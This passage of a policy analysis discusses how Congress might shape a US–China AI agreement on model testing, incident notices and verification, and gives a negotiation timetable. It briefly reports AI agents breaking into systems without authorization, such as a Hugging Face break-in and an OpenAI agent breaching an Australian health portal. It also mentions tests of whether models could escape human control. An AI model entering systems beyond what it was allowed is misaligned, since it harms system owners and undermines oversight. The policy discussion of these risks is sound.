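| Testing | Developers test their most capable models before releasing them or using them widely inside the company, to learn whether the models could help with a major cyberattack or a weapon of mass destruction, or escape human control. The governments exchange summaries of the methods and results. |
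| Incident notice | Each government tells the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operating from its territory has entered computers in the other country without permission, or caused serious harm there, including during a test. |
| Verification | Each government can confirm that the other's developers ran the tests they reported, by means that do not reveal model weights, trade secrets or unfixed security flaws. |

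Bessent's phrase about exchanging best practices before release would be too loose for a commitment on testing. Officials could satisfy it with a single afternoon of presentations, and it would not cover models that companies use only internally, like the one in the Hugging Face break-in. The sample wording covers those models, but "most capable" is still vague, and drafters will want to replace it with a number.

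The AI Kill Switch Act shows how numerical thresholds can make a rule too narrow. It covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and an operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, and a model that a Chinese company gives away may never earn that much. The cost threshold would also go out of date. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved each year, a model that cost $160 million when the agreement was signed would be covered, but an equally capable one trained a year later for $80 million would not, even though it was no safer.

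Incident notice has similar problems. If the governments promised to report only "serious incidents", each could decide that its own were not serious. If they had to report only deaths or large financial losses, they would stay silent about a break-in that did little damage but showed what an agent could do. The sample wording is too broad, since it covers every unauthorized entry. It would require a formal notice to Beijing even if an agent had only guessed the password of a forgotten test server, and after a hundred such notices, officials might stop reading them carefully.

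The sample wording also assumes that an AI system operates from one country and does its damage in the other. VOA reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian government health portal, and the wording would not cover that incident. It is unclear who would give notice about an agent running on rented servers in a third country, or about a freely downloaded model that its developer no longer controls.

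A more basic difficulty is that neither government would report its own deliberate operations. Sending a notice would therefore imply that the break-in was an accident, and an attacker could send one to disguise a deliberate break-in. The notice should include logs or other evidence that specialists could check, to help the receiving government decide whether to believe it.

Verification would mean little if developers only had to sign a statement that they had run the tests. Letting foreign inspectors examine the models themselves would be too strict, because American companies would refuse and the Liccardo–Kiley bill would forbid much of it. Random checks are a possible compromise. If a developer reports 20 tests and has faked three, a neutral laboratory that reruns five tests chosen at random has about a 60 percent chance of including at least one fake. Rerunning ten raises the chance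 to about 89 percent.

But the laboratory can check only the tests that developers report, so it would miss a secret model. Negotiators might add a count of large data centers, reasoning that nobody can train a powerful model without one. The count could also become outdated if developers learned to spread training across many small sites or to copy a larger model's abilities with little computing power.

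Any wording will soon be out of date, so the agreement itself should state the purpose and leave the thresholds to an annex that a joint commission could revise every six months. New START had a somewhat similar arrangement, in which a commission could make technical changes to the rules for carrying out the treaty as long as the changes did not affect either country's substantive rights. Senators will worry that a president could use an AI annex to take on new obligations without involving them. The commission should therefore give the congressional groups 30 days' notice of any change, and any change that creates a new obligation should go back to Congress.

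### From first notice to a vote in twelve months

Suppose Trump notified Congress in January 2027 that he wanted a binding agreement on testing and incident notices. The timetable below would be quick but possible.

| When | What would happen |
|---|---|
| January | The president gives notice. The Senate creates its group, and the Speaker appoints House members. |
| February | The groups hire staff and agree on rules for secrets. Committees hold public hearings on the aims, and the Senate adopts its objectives. |
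| March | Negotiators begin work on a text, with a congressional aide present. |
| April to June | Members receive a briefing every two weeks and read drafts in advance. By the end of May each member lists his remaining objections, and the administration says whether it wants a treaty or a statute. |
| July | The governments publish the text for 30 days, make last corrections and sign it. |
| August | The administration submits the agreement, with a bill for any changes in US law, while Congress is in recess. |
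| September and October | Committees hold hearings. |
| November | Committees vote and settle any conditions. |
| December | The Senate, or both houses, vote. |

This timetable leaves four months for the main negotiation, about as long as governments took to settle Germany's status in 1990, and five months between signature and vote. The INF Treaty took nearly six months to get from signature to vote, and New START took more than eight, so the timetable suits only a narrow agreement with few determined opponents. If the timetable slipped by more than a few weeks, the vote would fall in a presidential election year.

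The notice periods in the 2015 trade act would not fit within a year. The waiting periods before the talks, the signing and the bill would add up to 210 days, even if the talks took no longer than the notice of signing. Congress could then take 90 days in session, which might not fit in the remaining 155 days. Congress would have to shorten these periods for AI, and could justify doing so because an AI agreement would probably be far shorter than a trade agreement.

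### The case against

The strongest objection is that Congress might commit itself to limits before anyone knows where they belong. Liccardo wants the two countries to set "red lines now", according to IANS. Hickenlooper suggested considering a ban on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves. Companies already use AI to write much of their own software, so someone would have to define how much AI help counts as self-improvement. A senator who had voted for a ban would find it awkward to accept a more careful rule later, as John Kerry might have found with the Byrd–Hagel resolution. The Senate can reduce this risk by naming harms instead of techniques and by letting its objectives expire after two years, but it would still have to decide how much harm to allow.

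Leaks could weaken a bargaining position, as in other negotiations, but a leaked test result might also teach someone how to carry out an attack. Keeping the most dangerous details from the group and limiting the number of readers would help, though Chinese intelligence would surely take an interest in the aides. No arrangement removes this risk, and the administration would be right to withhold some information.

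Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object to the nine closed "AI Insight Forums" that Schumer organized in his last term as majority leader, where technology executives met senators without press or public. They argue that the closed meetings contributed to the failure of later AI bills, because few people outside understood why the bills were needed. Schumer blames Republicans for walking away from the negotiations, and both explanations may be partly true. A closed group under Schumer would invite the same complaint. Negotiators need to keep their fallback positions secret, but the Senate can debate its aims in public and publish a list of the group's meetings.

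Delay may matter more for AI than it did for missiles. The SS-20 did not change much while senators studied the INF Treaty, but AI developers could release several generations of models during a twelve-month calendar. That is a reason to keep the incident channel out of the process. The channel needs no vote, and the president should be able to open it while members follow the slower talks on testing. The group should advise him on how to run the channel, but it should not make its support depend on other demands.

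Trump may prefer not to have a vote. Reuters reported in September that he considered existing powers adequate, suggesting he would not sign new AI rules. On November 22 he wrote that it would be "very hard" for him to work with Schumer as majority leader, according to The Rio Times. He can make non-binding promises to Xi for the rest of his term without asking anyone. No observer group can prevent that, and this objection can be only partly answered.

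Congress could put incident reporting or a briefing requirement into the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to veto. Trump did veto one in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. Members could also point out that the next president can easily drop an informal promise made by Trump. That might not persuade Trump, but China may want a commitment that will outlast his presidency, which might give him a reason to involve Congress.

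### Early signs of failure

The groups would need some way to tell by about April whether the arrangement was working. These signs should worry them:

- The administration sends State Department officials to brief members, while Treasury officials who were in the room stay away.
- Drafts reach the group after the Chinese side has seen them.
- Members of one party start writing their own reports, as Kyl did for Republicans in November 2009.
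- A senator gets what he asked for and replies with a new demand, more than once.
- Washington and Beijing describe the same promise differently, and a month later nobody has reconciled the two versions.
- Fewer than half the members attend, or they send aides who cannot speak for them.

One of these alone might be an accident, since a busy week in the Senate can keep members away from any meeting. If drafts kept arriving late, the group should complain publicly while the negotiators still wanted its help. If one party had begun to work against the other, more briefings would probably make things worse. The leaders would do better to replace a co-chairman or ask the holdouts to state in writing what they want in exchange for their support.
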